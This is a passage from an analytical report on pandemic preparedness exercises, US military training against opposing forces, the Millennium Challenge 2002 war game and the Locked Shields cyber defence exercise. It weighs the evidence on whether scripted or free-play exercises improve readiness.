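| Found and not acted on | Unclear federal leadership and too few American-made masks | Crimson Contagion | States competed with each other for supplies |
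| Not found | How to run mass testing, mass tracing or a lockdown | No British exercise | The government built a testing and tracing system from scratch |
| Not found | How to stop an outbreak in its first weeks | Cygnus began in week seven | Contact tracing in the community stopped in March 2020 |
| Not found | Which people a pandemic would hurt most | None of twelve exercises that two experts reviewed for the Inquiry | Higher death rates among disabled people, some ethnic minorities and residents of poor areas |

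Most of what officials fixed required only drafting, while most of what they left undone needed staff, equipment and money. The exception was the paper on South Korea, which officials left unwritten even though it required only drafting.

### Was it the script or the follow-up?

There is plenty of evidence that the follow-up was poor. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete across the UK. The ministerial committee that received the results never met after February 2017. The board of officials it set up to act on them did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Nobody took responsibility for the actions from Alice.

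Secrecy made this worse. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Hallett concludes that the reports had become an end in themselves.

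If officials had carried out all 22 lessons on time, Britain would have entered 2020 with better plans for care homes and excess deaths, which might have saved many lives, but it would still have had no way to test and trace on a large scale. Cygnus could not reveal that gap because its scenario began after the point at which tracing might have worked.

The problem went back to the national risk assessment. The 2019 edition estimated that the worst reasonable influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, without counting any measures that might reduce the number. It put the worst reasonable outbreak of any other new disease at 2,000 cases and 200 deaths, because officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control it. The exercises followed the same division, with Cygnus covering a disease that was already everywhere and Alice covering one that a few specialist teams could handle. Neither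 covered a new disease that might become a pandemic but that a large effort could still slow. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had compared the two exercises and asked about such a disease. An exercise based on the government's own assumptions can test how well people carry out the plan, but it will rarely show that the assumptions are wrong.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat at the time, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that no government can prepare for everything, so the system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly, and that her team did not have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. That position is reasonable if the general capabilities exist, but in this case they didn't, and Exercise Shipshape had already pointed to contact tracing, quarantine, border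 checks and spare hospital capacity in 2003.

On balance, poor follow-up looks like a larger failure than the choice of scenarios. Even with poorly chosen scenarios, players kept raising testing, isolation, borders and care homes. The scripts mainly hid how large the response would have to be. South Korea's experience roughly supports this. After an outbreak in 2015, the country built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand quickly, and it was able to detect COVID-19 in January 2020. However, the deaths and disruption of the earlier outbreak probably persuaded its government more than any exercise report could have.

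### Why a virus suits a script

Unlike a thinking opponent, a virus spreads according to its biology and people's behavior, both of which planners can estimate roughly from past outbreaks. If they fix a rate of spread in advance and get it wrong, someone can find and correct the error. They can also use a model to calculate how the players' measures would change the number of cases, so that decisions affect the outcome without anyone having to play the disease.

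New variants can make a measure that worked in one year fail in the next, because evolution favours versions of a virus that spread faster or infect people who are already immune. The mutations arise by chance, with no opponent choosing them to defeat the plan, so organisers can write a variant into the events list as an inject. None of the four exercises did much with this idea, and Hallett now wants exercises that cover multiple waves over several years.

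People's behaviour is much harder to script. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that he would have been very surprised if a scientific committee had considered lockdowns between emergencies without a senior politician asking it to. As a result, officials had never rehearsed a stay-at-home order or worked out its costs. British output fell by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Later, according to LBC, the contact-tracing system had about 4.5 million adults isolating at home in a single week, and the press called the resulting widespread absences from work the "pingdemic".

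Politics also departed from the exercises' scripts. The UK government controls the borders, while each of the four nations runs its own health policy, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, said this confused the response at the borders. The exercises also did not include a second emergency, like Operation Yellowhammer, that took staff away from preparing for the first.

### What Pegasus did differently

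Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years to test the response at every stage, from the first outbreak to the later waves. She also wanted an outside red team of independent experts to challenge the planning with "what if" questions, not to play the enemy. She said governments should publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

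Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first test of these ideas. Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered in turn the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage, according to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* classes it as a Tier 1 exercise, meaning that ministers participate and COBR meets.

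Pegasus therefore corrected the two main faults of the Cygnus scenario by dropping influenza and starting at the beginning of the outbreak. Players had to try to contain the disease before moving on to coping with it, and the three weeks between sessions gave them time to absorb each stage before the next. The exercise still used a single disease. The government said that the lessons would apply to others, which sounds much like its old assumption about influenza, although lessons from a scenario that includes containment should transfer better.

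Little of what the players found is public. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that interim findings would go into a new national strategy, a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer, and the full report would come in winter (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, replaced the 2011 influenza strategy and drew on early findings from the exercise. The measures in the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* include new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing and bigger stocks of the chemicals that tests need. These measures address the gaps that Hallett described, so it is hard to tell how much Pegasus added to the Inquiry's findings.

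Live play in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). Counted from then, Hallett's three-month deadline passed in early February 2026. Ministers can argue that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase, but a winter report would probably be late even if the three months were counted from the summer.

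## Does training against a free opposing force make soldiers better?

Soldiers, unlike pandemic planners, have to expect an enemy who studies their plans. Since the late 1960s the American armed forces have set up schools and training centres where a standing opposing force tries to beat the trainees. A few of these have before-and-after figures, which suggest that the training works but rarely show how much of the gain comes from the opponent's freedom to choose its moves.

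### A rotation at the National Training Center

The US Army opened its National Training Center in 1981 on nearly 640,000 acres of California's Mojave Desert. A full-time opposing force lives there. In the late Cold War, it was made up of American tank soldiers playing a Soviet regiment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A visiting unit would spend up to a year preparing for fourteen days in the field. When Cancian (2002) described the centre to his fellow Marines in *What Are We Afraid Of?*, nine brigades a year, each with several thousand soldiers, trained there.

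On arrival, the crews collect vehicles from the centre's pool. The brigade receives a mission, such as breaking through a defended line, and its staff plan the attack and issue orders. The opposing force knows the ground, has practised a few simple enemy tactics thoroughly, and is free to fight to win. Lasers simulate bullets and tank shells, and sensors register the hits, which prevents disputes over who shot whom. Staff then replay the fight to the brigade in an after-action review. In Cancian's example of a typical verdict, the task force put too little strength into its main attack, failed in its mission and lost two-thirds of its combat power. The brigade then fights its next battle.

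The opposing force usually wins, and the Army treats defeat as part of the training. The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, lists the expectation of failure as a key element of such centres, along with an independent opponent, an instrumented range and frank review. Cancian notes that the centre simulates artillery and air attack poorly, cannot reproduce the fear of combat, and requires a lot of money and time.

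Part-time opponents cost less than full-time ones but provide worse training. In 1989 the US Air Force had four squadrons of 24 aircraft each whose only job was to play the enemy. By December 1999 it had eight to ten aircraft for this role and was borrowing the rest, with their pilots, from ordinary squadrons. According to the Defense Science Board, the borrowed aircraft performed just like the trainees' own, and their pilots picked up bad habits by imitating enemy tactics.

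### The Navy's fighter school

The most famous evidence for opposed training comes from the air war over North Vietnam, which *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reviews in detail. Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots shot down 118 of North Vietnam's Soviet-built MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft in return, a ratio of about two to one. In Korea, the Air Force's ratio had ranged from nearly five to one to almost fourteen to one.

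Training was one of the causes. In a standard six-month period before the war, an Air Force fighter pilot flew more than 100 practice missions against ground targets and six against other aircraft. To prevent accidents, commanders restricted manoeuvres and let pilots practise only against their own type of aircraft.

In 1968 the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its pilots were shooting down so few MiGs. His recommendations included a school for air combat, and the first class of the Navy Fighter Weapons School, known as Top Gun, graduated in April 1969. Combat veterans taught the students, who practised against aircraft similar to the MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972 more than 200 aviators had gone through the school and returned to teach their squadrons. The Air Force didn't change its training in time to affect the Vietnam War.

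A bombing halt from late 1968 until 1972 split the air war into two periods. The Defense Science Board called the result one of the best experiments in warfare ever conducted, although it was unplanned.

| | MiGs shot down | Own aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Navy, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
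| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

If the Navy had lost aircraft at the Air Force's rate in 1972, it would have lost twelve while shooting down 24 MiGs, instead of two. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The Navy's exact ratio is less certain, because two more losses would have halved it. Its ratio before the halt is also uncertain, since the Defense Science Board counts ten Navy losses against nine MiGs in the last months of that period, while Angevine counts six losses.

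### What else changed over Vietnam

The Navy also had a better missile. Its AIM-9G, a version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder, brought down a MiG in 23 of 50 firings. The Air Force could not fit this model to its launchers, and its own new Sidewinder scored four kills in 31 attempted launches in late 1972. But training partly explains why the two services relied on different missiles. Both carried the radar-guided Sparrow, which malfunctioned two times out of three, and Top Gun's instructors urged students to avoid it. The Navy made all but one of its kills with Sidewinders, while the Air Force made 30 of its 48 with Sparrows.

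The two services also flew different missions. According to HistoryNet, the Navy mainly attacked targets near the coast, where radar ships could warn its pilots of approaching MiGs, so its fighters were free to seek them out. Air Force fighters more often had to stay close to the bombers they were escorting. Aircraft fighting from a defensive position made up 65 per cent of the Air Force's losses, compared with 20 per cent for the Navy and Marines. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the services. They explain less of the Navy's own improvement, because its worst results came after the ships received better radar in early 1967.

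The Air Force improved its kill ratio by giving pilots better warning, without training them against an opposing force. In the summer of 1972 it began combining radar data with intercepted enemy radio traffic and sending the results to its pilots. The ratio then rose to almost four to one, even though the system often broke down.

The two services' pilots also differed in experience. The Air Force did not want to send any pilot to Southeast Asia twice until every pilot had gone once, and by June 1968 its average pilot facing MiGs had 240 hours in his type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965. The Navy sent a smaller group of pilots back repeatedly. But it seems to have done so in its bad years too, so this difference also explains the gap between the services better than it explains the Navy's progress.

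Angevine considers training the key difference. The best support for his view comes from the Navy's rivals in the Air Force, whose crews named the Navy's training programme as the first reason for its success in interviews after the war. Navy fliers back from a second tour described their fights with MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

Top Gun very probably helped a lot. But its students got several things at once, including more practice in air combat, advice on which missile to fire, and skilled opponents in unfamiliar aircraft. The ratios don't show how much each one contributed, and nobody ran a second school with scripted opponents for comparison.

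### Red Flag and the first ten missions

The Air Force had studied its losses in a series of reports called Project Red Baron. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force summary, records that pilots who were shot down had rarely seen the enemy aircraft, and that few had any experience against small, agile fighters. The Air Force first took this as a reason to improve its warning systems and weapons. The study also recommended practice against captured enemy aircraft or realistic substitutes, and in October 1972 the Air Force formed its first squadron to play the enemy.

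In 1975 the US Air Force started Red Flag, a series of large exercises in Nevada, to simulate a pilot's first ten combat missions. Its founders knew of research showing that most combat losses came in those missions. According to Cancian, a pilot had a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first engagement and a 90 per cent chance by the tenth.

The reasoning assumes that survivors had learnt something, but the figures would look the same if nobody had. Suppose half the pilots are good and survive 90 per cent of missions, while the other half are poor and survive 30 per cent. On the first mission, 60 per cent of all pilots survive. Most of the dead are poor pilots, so the survival rate rises to 75 per cent on the second mission, 84 per cent on the third and almost 90 per cent by the fifth, without any pilot improving.

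H. K. Weiss, who compiled the classic figures on air combat, believed that aces were born. In his data, a pilot with five kills had a 95 per cent chance of winning his next decisive fight, while a novice had less than an even chance. The Defense Science Board replied that Top Gun had shown people could learn much of this skill without bloodshed. That is a fair inference from the Navy's improvement, but it means the case for Red Flag depends largely on evidence from Top Gun. CSBA's *U.S. Combat Training, Operational Art and Strategic Competence*, a summary of a think-tank report, sensibly calls it a "hope" that realistic training could give novices the proficiency of survivors.

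### Did Army units improve?

According to Defense Science Board figures from about 1987, two weeks at the National Training Center multiplied a unit's likelihood of winning an engagement by 30 for light infantry platoons, 15 for combined-arms teams, and 5 for regiments and brigades. If these are ordinary probabilities, the platoons must have won at most one engagement in 30 when they arrived, since a probability can't exceed 1. The multiples therefore reflect how badly units did on arrival as much as how good they became.

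The gains also came at the training site, where units may have learnt to beat that particular opponent on that ground. The Board admitted that data from the centres were sparse and that much of its report was "more anecdotal and less quantitative" than its members would have liked. *Impact of the Army's National Training Center* (1984), by Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed units before and after their visits and concluded only that the training should help in the long term. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) concluded that the full training benefits of the Army's combat training centres were not being realized.

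Supporters usually point to the Gulf War of 1991. The Defense Science Board wrote that the Army's first battle in every earlier war had been a disaster, and that this one succeeded after a decade of training against the opposing force. But American forces also had far better equipment than the Iraqis and attacked on the ground after more than five weeks of bombing, so the victory is weak evidence for any one cause. Winning the first battle is still the aim, and *Reconnaissance-Strike Battle in the Mojave Desert* (Black, Fulcher and colleagues, 2025) describes how a unit called Centaur Squadron prepares soldiers for it.

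An earlier test of a new anti-tank vehicle shows more clearly what a free opponent can reveal. For *Battlefield Realism*, Warnick and Smith (1981) surveyed 124 participants, most of them Marines, after repeated battles against a force using Soviet tactics. The Marines' officers had judged the unit well trained, yet the opposing force frequently beat it in the first weeks. The Marines said they didn't need to do their jobs differently, only faster and with fewer mistakes. Cancian quotes the officer who ran the test as saying they lost "battle after battle" until they developed techniques that worked.

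The survey relies on self-reports, and Marines who had fought the same enemy many times would be expected to get better at fighting it. The survey's evidence about how ready they were beforehand is stronger, because their officers had misjudged their readiness.

Skills also fade. In 241 practice bombing runs that the Center for Naval Analyses reviewed, 14 hours of flying at another Navy school cut the average miss from about 200 feet to 60. Forty-five days later, the pilots were no more accurate than before the training. In Iraq in 1998, Navy crews hit 40 per cent of their targets on the first night and 70 per cent on the third, apparently because they were regaining their skills in combat. These pilots were practising accuracy rather than tactics against an opponent, but there is little reason to think that tactical skill lasts much longer without practice.

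### Fifteen days in Poland

A more recent exercise, Rifle Focus, used neither lasers nor a permanent opponent. *Train to Outthink, Outmaneuver, and Outfight the Enemy* (Chang, 2022) describes how an American battalion in Poland set its companies against each other for 15 days in 2021. Two companies fought while the third refereed, and then they rotated. Each side had about 200 soldiers and 40 vehicles. Destroying a fuel truck earned 55 points and killing a rifleman earned one, so the scoring rewarded crippling the enemy more than killing many soldiers. When one side captured the other's radio plan, the director let it use the plan for several hours.

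When the two sides lost each other in the forest, he sometimes intervened by supplying intelligence or setting a deadline for an attack.

The winning company's commander called it the most effective training he had ever experienced, though one would expect the winner to praise it. The most precise improvement Chang reports is that one company cut the time it needed to leave its base after an alert from almost four hours to 52 minutes, in two days. That is a routine task that a company could practise with a stopwatch and no enemy. Competition may have motivated the soldiers to improve their time, but there was no comparison group to show whether an ordinary drill would have done as well.

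### Why most exercises keep to the script

Cancian's main complaint was that the Marine Corps hardly used free play, though its doctrine praises it. In the typical exercise he described, the enemy was told when to resist and when to fall back, and it was fair to say that the Marine side "always wins." Marines who had experimented with different formats in the 1980s judged whether an exercise was really free by whether the Marines ever lost. In a free-play exercise at one of their schools in 1982, the side playing the Marines lost three times.

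Ten years later, two captains writing for the Marine Corps Association similarly complained that the training unit could choose its moves only within narrow limits, while a central coordinator who knew all its plans controlled the enemy. They contrasted this with "The War", a seven-day exercise for new lieutenants in which each student company split into two sides and planned all its own operations. It had no master scenario events list. The instructors held the after-action review at the end, when each side could hear what the other had been thinking.

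Cost explains part of the preference for scripts, as Cancian acknowledged, and commanders' career concerns explain some of it too. Warnick and Smith cite earlier research in which Army commanders resisted realistic opponents because they feared that a defeat would hurt their evaluations. Members of one unit trained in Soviet tactics said that brigade and battalion commanders did not want their soldiers to face the unit and lose. Warnick and Smith warned that managers of the new National Training Center would be pressured to "water down" the opposing force. Commanders and organisers also have to agree on what to do when the opponent wins too early, an issue that caused a public quarrel after Millennium Challenge 2002.

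### Maple Resolve and the need to certify

Canada's main army exercise, Maple Resolve, has an opposing force that can often choose its own tactics. But Boisvert-Novak (2018), in *Surviving Contact*, calls the exercise "largely scripted" because the organisers divide it into set phases of attack, defence and stability operations. He was the operations officer of an infantry battalion in the 2018 exercise and wrote the paper as a student at the Canadian Forces College.

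The battalion had orders to destroy an enemy position guarding crossing points over a gap. Its commander and staff wanted to pin the enemy there while the rest of the brigade crossed further north and cut the position off, but the organisers made them attack directly. The battalion suffered heavy simulated losses, and the brigade's advance slowed. He writes that the observers later admitted they had needed a direct attack to certify the battalion on one of its required tasks.

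This is one officer's account of a plan his superiors overruled, and the plan might have failed. The enemy could have escaped or attacked the brigade as it crossed. It is fair to object that the organisers left the plan untested when they had an opponent on the field who could have tested it.

Still, the organisers had a reason, since a government needs to know that a battalion can attack a defended position before sending it to war. A commander who keeps finding ways around such positions doesn't demonstrate that ability. Boisvert-Novak calls the need to certify battalions legitimate and wants free play to complement structured training once soldiers have the technical skills.

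The Defense Science Board's account of learning suggests the same order. Fighting depends on layers of simpler skills, and a unit that has not mastered them will gain little from training against a good opponent. The Canadian Army could have certified the battalion in the head-on attack before Maple Resolve, against an enemy ordered to stay put, and then let it try going around the crossing during the exercise.

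## What happened when the opposing force struck first in Millennium Challenge 2002?

The American armed forces held Millennium Challenge 2002 from 24 July to 15 August. Its organisers overruled the opposing force, whereas those of Maple Resolve overruled the unit they were training. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. On the fourth day he attacked the American fleet and, in the computer models, knocked out about nineteen ships. The organisers restored most of them, and two days later they began giving orders to his staff without going through him.

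Van Riper set out his objections in a memo dated 12 August, which the National Security Archive holds as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after an archive employee requested it, according to the archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The memo is one side's account, since Van Riper had doubted the ideas being tested before the exercise began and could not see Blue's information while it ran. But the generals in charge have confirmed several of the main events it describes.

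### Size, cost and purpose

Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together, ran the exercise on Congress's orders. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let American forces finish in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. Blue's staff had a new intelligence database, the operational net assessment, for predicting how the enemy would react to each move.

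Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials. He counts 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people, and Van Riper led an opposing force of 90.

The commonly cited cost of $250 million appeared in a report carried by Dawn before the exercise began, so it was originally an estimate. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002) put the command's budget for all its experiments that year at about $103 million, and the command planned to spend about half of that on Millennium Challenge. The services paid for their own troops, so the $250 million probably includes their share and the two years of preparation.

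The game was set in 2007. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country called Red, while an ambassador played its ruler. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes the setting as Iran with a regime more like Iraq's. Shortly before the start, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, called the exercise "free play" and said the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

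### What Red could not do before the start

In the exercise's scenario, American ships and troops moved into the Gulf during the seventeen days before play began. Van Riper had planned to lay mines and fire missiles at the ships from unidentified merchant vessels during that period. The control group did not allow it, because Blue's staff could not have adjusted their orders between the last preparatory session and the start. When play opened, the carrier group, the amphibious ships and the first army and air units were already in place.

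Red also could not begin any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The control group said it had too few people to run the models around the clock. On the first two days, the group stopped Van Riper from making his relationship with Red's ruler look ambiguous, because the civilian officials who would have had to work out the truth were busy with their regular jobs.

The organisers limited Red to equipment it could plausibly own in 2007 but gave Blue an airborne laser and other systems still in development. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than the Navy would have owned, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He wrote that nobody should draw conclusions from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence.

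### The strike of 27 July

Van Riper thought Blue had told him when it would attack. A declaration dated 25 July listed eight demands and set a deadline of ten in the morning on 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. The Bush administration had recently announced that the United States might strike first against threats, and he decided to do the same against the fleet.

On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft in Van Riper's plan flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait, and he attacked. According to Zenko, Van Riper's forces fired missiles from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft with their radios off, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks and intercepts incoming missiles. Van Riper recalled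 that it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

Red had kept its plans off the radio by sending sensitive orders by courier and using flashing lights from control towers to clear aircraft for take-off. Even so, in a database entry dated 15 July, Blue judged that Red was practising to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from several directions at almost the same moment.

Van Riper wrote that the small boats, fishing fleet and pirates had "minimal effects", and a reporter later quoted him as attributing most of the losses to cruise missiles, though retellings tend to dwell on the speedboats. The archive's phrase "low-tech warfare" describes his couriers and signal lights better than his weapons.

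### How many ships did Blue lose?

Zenko reports that nineteen ships were sunk, including the carrier, and so does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Judging by Van Riper's memo, "sunk" is too strong for some of the nineteen. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare, who had commanded a unit that teaches damage control, assessed the hits. The memo's table separates ships destroyed from ships out of action, and it lists at least two ships as "destroyed" in one column and "out of action" in another.

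Staff found that the models prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so the officer later removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This reduced his total by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

The control group allowed four losses, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the group worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. He says its rulings kept differing from the models' results for the rest of the exercise, on land and in the air as well.

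### From 29 July, orders from above

The control group rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again at 3:40 the next morning. The final version allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight on land at night. On the same day the exercise director began sending instructions directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, because Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings. StrategyPage (2002), a military commentary site, reported that outside the exercise this officer worked for the head of the referees.

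A message that afternoon listed Red's remaining air defences. Their crews were to switch on their radars and let Blue strike them. If the strikes did not clear a path, the operators would turn off the surviving defences between three and five in the morning. Zenko adds that the control group forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down six days into the exercise, and stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

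Van Riper had also said on 29 July that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The organisers gave three reasons for not allowing it. The exercise director said it did not fit the character of the general Van Riper was playing, although Van Riper replied that the character's written description clearly included it. On 1 August the control group turned down a second request because Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had. Kernan later told reporters that the real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not have waited for the chemicals to clear. Kernan's reason is the most convincing, but it is unrelated to what an enemy would do.

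On 5 August Blue's staff found they could not gather enough forces to take four disputed islands. The control group told Red to surrender two of them, so that Blue would have to plan an attack on only the other two. Blue was also hunting Van Riper's character but could not find him in the models. From 5 August the organisers scripted the character's location each day, until special forces killed him as planned on 9 August.

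The exercise lasted 23 days, and the opposing force was free to start a fight for twelve hours a day on about six of them, or roughly one hour in eight.

### What Joint Forces Command said in its defence

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered the criticism on 17 September. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), contains a stronger defense of the exercise than the word "rigged" suggests. Asked whether the fleet had been sunk, Kernan said, "True, it was."

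Their first argument was that the paratroopers and Marines would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk. These troops had left their normal training to take part in landings on fixed dates, with ships and aircraft that the war in Afghanistan also needed. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about navies, calls a reset normal in such cases because nobody holds an exercise simply to see who wins.

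Kernan also said the simulation had put the fleet at an unfair disadvantage. The real ships kept to set lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions. The Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian ships and aircraft.

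The *Antietam* correction fixes only part of this problem. It removes the missiles launched from aircraft, but not those launched from shore and sea, and it doesn't correct the ships' positions. Red, however, had lost its chance to attack while the fleet was sailing into the Gulf, when the ships would have been most exposed. Some errors helped Red and others hurt it, and nobody can now say how many ships Red would have sunk in a fair model.

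The generals' third argument was that Van Riper had misunderstood the event. Kernan said an exercise tests troops against known standards, while an experiment tries out new ideas and needs certain things to happen. Cash, a former commander of the National Training Center, added that even there the opposing force's commander can't do as he likes, because his job is to provide the conditions in which the visiting unit trains. This suggests those battles are not the pure free play they are usually taken to be. Kernan had called Millennium Challenge an experiment beforehand and expected some of the ideas to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. But he had also promised free play, and in September he said he wished he hadn't used the term.

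This argument seems to me to work against the command, or at least against what it claimed.

 

From 29 July the exercise no longer tested rapid decisive operations, because the concept could not fail. Kernan insisted that his staff "did not preconceive anything", but the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, concedes that the organisers constrained the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted".

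### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported finding is that Blue's staff did not see the attack coming. This finding doesn't depend on the models because it concerns what people understood before any missile was fired. Cash, who knew both sides' plans, said the database "obviously" failed. He watched the staff miss the signs while Bell, their commander, sensed something was wrong. Van Riper, on the opposing side, points to the same failure and cites the entry of 15 July as evidence.

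The claim that a poorer enemy could sink an American carrier group in ten minutes is much weaker. The exercise gives some reason to worry about many missiles arriving at once in narrow waters, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of the losses.

The evidence contradicts a spokesman's claim, reported in iiab.live's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (a copy of the Wikipedia article), that the exercise validated all of the command's major ideas. In September, Kernan put forward only two of the four main ideas and said the technology behind the database was not ready. Some of the database's apparent successes were also artificial. At a review on 1 August, Bell credited it with the plan for a raid on a terrorist group, but Van Riper writes that the control group had given Blue the information directly and that staff tied it to the database afterwards.

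Findings about procedures are more reliable because they do not depend on who won. Bell kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft in flight, and Kernan wanted to buy the equipment he used at once. Van Riper accepted that the exercise might have helped develop such techniques.

Some of his own conclusions also need qualifying, because he could judge only what Red experienced. He reported almost no Blue propaganda or psychological operations, but control staff told him afterwards that there had been many and that the products had never reached his team.

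Bell told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he should have. Bell applied what he learned from the exercise in his own commands, where he estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

### How free play turns back into a script

No single decision by the organisers ended free play, and most of the decisions had a sensible reason. The table lists the main ones, with a safeguard against each.

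| How Red lost its freedom | In Millennium Challenge | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Closed periods | No attacks during the deployment, and none by Red at night | Announce them beforehand, apply them to both sides, and list what they leave untested |
| Forbidden weapons | No sarin, for three different reasons | Agree on Red's weapons, and when it may use them, before play starts |
| Reversed adjudication | About nineteen lost ships became four | Keep the first result as a finding, then restart as a separate run |
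| A bypassed commander | Orders went to the chief of staff | Send every instruction through Red's commander, in writing |
| Outcomes written backwards | Two islands surrendered, and a scripted hiding place | Label them as injects and leave them out of the evidence |
| Help for one side | Blue received intelligence from the control group | Log everything the control group gives each team |

The control group could have restarted the exercise with little disruption. It could have recorded the loss of the fleet, spent a day asking why the staff had missed the warning, and then put the ships back for the landings. Blue would still have had its training, and readers of the final report would have known which results came from which run.

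Several of the other problems came from the live troops' timetable. Kernan suggested a remedy when he said he would rather try out ideas in simulation, where the organisers can stop, go back and rerun an event. But a simulation alone would not have shown whether real aircraft and paratroopers could carry out the plan. Organisers could use both methods by running the free-play game first and holding the live landings weeks later, whoever won the game.

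It would also help if the people who judge what each attack achieved were not responsible for keeping the exercise on schedule. In Millennium Challenge the control group did both, so every Red success made more work for its referees and put the landings at risk. Referees who answered to someone outside the exercise would have less reason to rule against Red.

Red's commander should also be able to publish his own account. Zenko writes that Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and never heard back. The report took 22 years to become public, and by then the command that ran the exercise no longer existed.

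Some limits need no remedy. Van Riper rated each one by how much it would distort the assessment, and he thought the changes to the night rules and the one-sided news broadcasts did little harm. The ban on attacking the deployment was more serious. According to GAO, the exercise was meant to test American forces against a regional power that could try to keep them out, but they were already in the region when play began.

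## How free is the red team in Locked Shields?

Locked Shields is a yearly exercise in which a red team attacks computer networks and blue teams from many countries defend them. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, runs it. Before play begins, the organisers set the red team's targets, objectives and timing, but the attackers choose their methods. The red team therefore works to a plan from the start, whereas Van Riper expected to act freely in Millennium Challenge and lost that freedom within a week.

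Locked Shields grew out of an exercise that Estonia and Sweden held together in 2008. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) gives the latest figures as 41 nations, more than 4,000 people, 16 blue teams and about 8,000 attacks over two days.

The centre published the number of attacks on the opening day, and AM.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026), an Estonian news report, calls it a forecast. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business and a partner in the exercise, later wrote of "more than 8,000". Rain Ottis, who has helped run the exercise throughout its history, also gives about 8,000 for 2024, when there were 18 blue teams. The figure is therefore best read as a planned workload, about 500 attacks per team in 2026. If the red team had a completely free hand, the centre could hardly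 have announced the total on the first morning.

### Nine days to learn the network, two to defend it

Each blue team plays a rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia, a fictional country under attack. Most teams stay in their own countries and connect over the internet to a cyber range, a closed set of computers where people can attack networks without harming anyone. The 2024 range had about 5,000 devices (Ottis, 2024, *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*). Most were virtual machines, computers imitated in software, but some parts of the power, water and air defence systems were real equipment.

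Every blue team starts with an identical network that the organisers have deliberately made insecure. According to *Locked Shields 2013*, a briefing for the centre (Kasak, 2013), that year's networks had software without security updates, websites with well-known flaws, configuration mistakes, and malicious programs that the organisers had installed beforehand.

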